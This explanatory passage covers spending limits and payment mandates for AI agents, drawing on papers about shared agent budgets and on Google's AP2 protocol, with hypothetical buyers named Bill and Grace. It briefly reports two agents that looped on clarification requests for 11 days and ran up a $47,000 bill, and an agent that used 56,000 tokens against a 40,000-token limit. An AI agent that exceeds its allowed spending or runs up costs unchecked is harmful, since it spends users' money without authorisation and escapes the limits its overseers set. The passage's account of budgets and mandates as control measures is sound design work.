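A spending limit reduces the damage an agent can do before anyone notices. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes giving a group of agents one shared budget. An agent that passes work to others must fund them from its own share, so creating more agents cannot increase the total budget.

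In 50 trials with teams of three agents, the agents' shares never added up to more than the team's budget. One agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) still used 56,000. The software gets a request's token count only when the request ends, so it can stop the next request but not the current one.

Agents can also exceed a shared payment limit when a payment that seemed to have failed goes through late. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a limit of two payments, one for each of two agents. One agent pays successfully. The other sends its payment but gets no reply, so the software assumes that the payment failed and returns the allowance to the pool. The first agent then uses that allowance for another payment, and the delayed payment also goes through, bringing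 the total to three.

Zhu and Wang's system keeps the allowance reserved until it has proof of what happened. In their tests, which included crashes, repeated messages and late payments, the agents never exceeded the limit. But if no proof arrives, an allowance can stay reserved indefinitely, and in a chain of contracts other parties may be waiting for that money.

A budget of this kind can limit actions as well as spending. Bill could allow his agent only one open offer at a time, which would stop it from holding provisional offers on ten houses. But Bill sets the limit, and the sellers suffer if he sets it too high. All payments and offers must also pass through a gateway that everyone trusts.

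### Making one purchase depend on another

Grace would be safer if the hotel couldn't charge her until the airline had confirmed her flight. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, has no standard way to express that condition. AP2 does work between organisations that don't trust one another, because sellers and payment companies check the user's permission for themselves and the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker.

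Under AP2, Grace signs one digital permission, called a mandate, for what her agent may buy and another for how it may pay. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, she can restrict the sellers, items, price, payment method and dates, cap the total of repeated payments, and tie a payment to its own purchase. The documentation lists no condition that ties one purchase to another.

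Grace also can't cover both bookings with one mandate if she buys from two companies, because the current version doesn't let an agent split a mandate across several checkouts. She would sign separate mandates for the flight and the hotel, and the hotel could still charge her after the flight booking had failed.

Google's launch post for its payment protocol AP2, quoted in *Google launches new protocol for agent-driven purchases*, describes an agent that finds a flight and hotel and books both "simultaneously". One of the two bookings can still fail. An earlier version of AP2 listed support for complex transactions with several merchants as a long-term goal.

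AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets developers define new conditions, so they could add the missing one. For example, the hotel payment could require a receipt signed by the airline. Grace would then never pay for a hotel without a flight, but she could still end up with a flight and no hotel, and her agent would have to cancel the flight. Every company that checked the mandate would also need software that could process the new condition, because AP2 requires them to reject any condition they don't recognise. For now, Grace's simplest option is to buy the flight and the hotel from one travel company in a single checkout.
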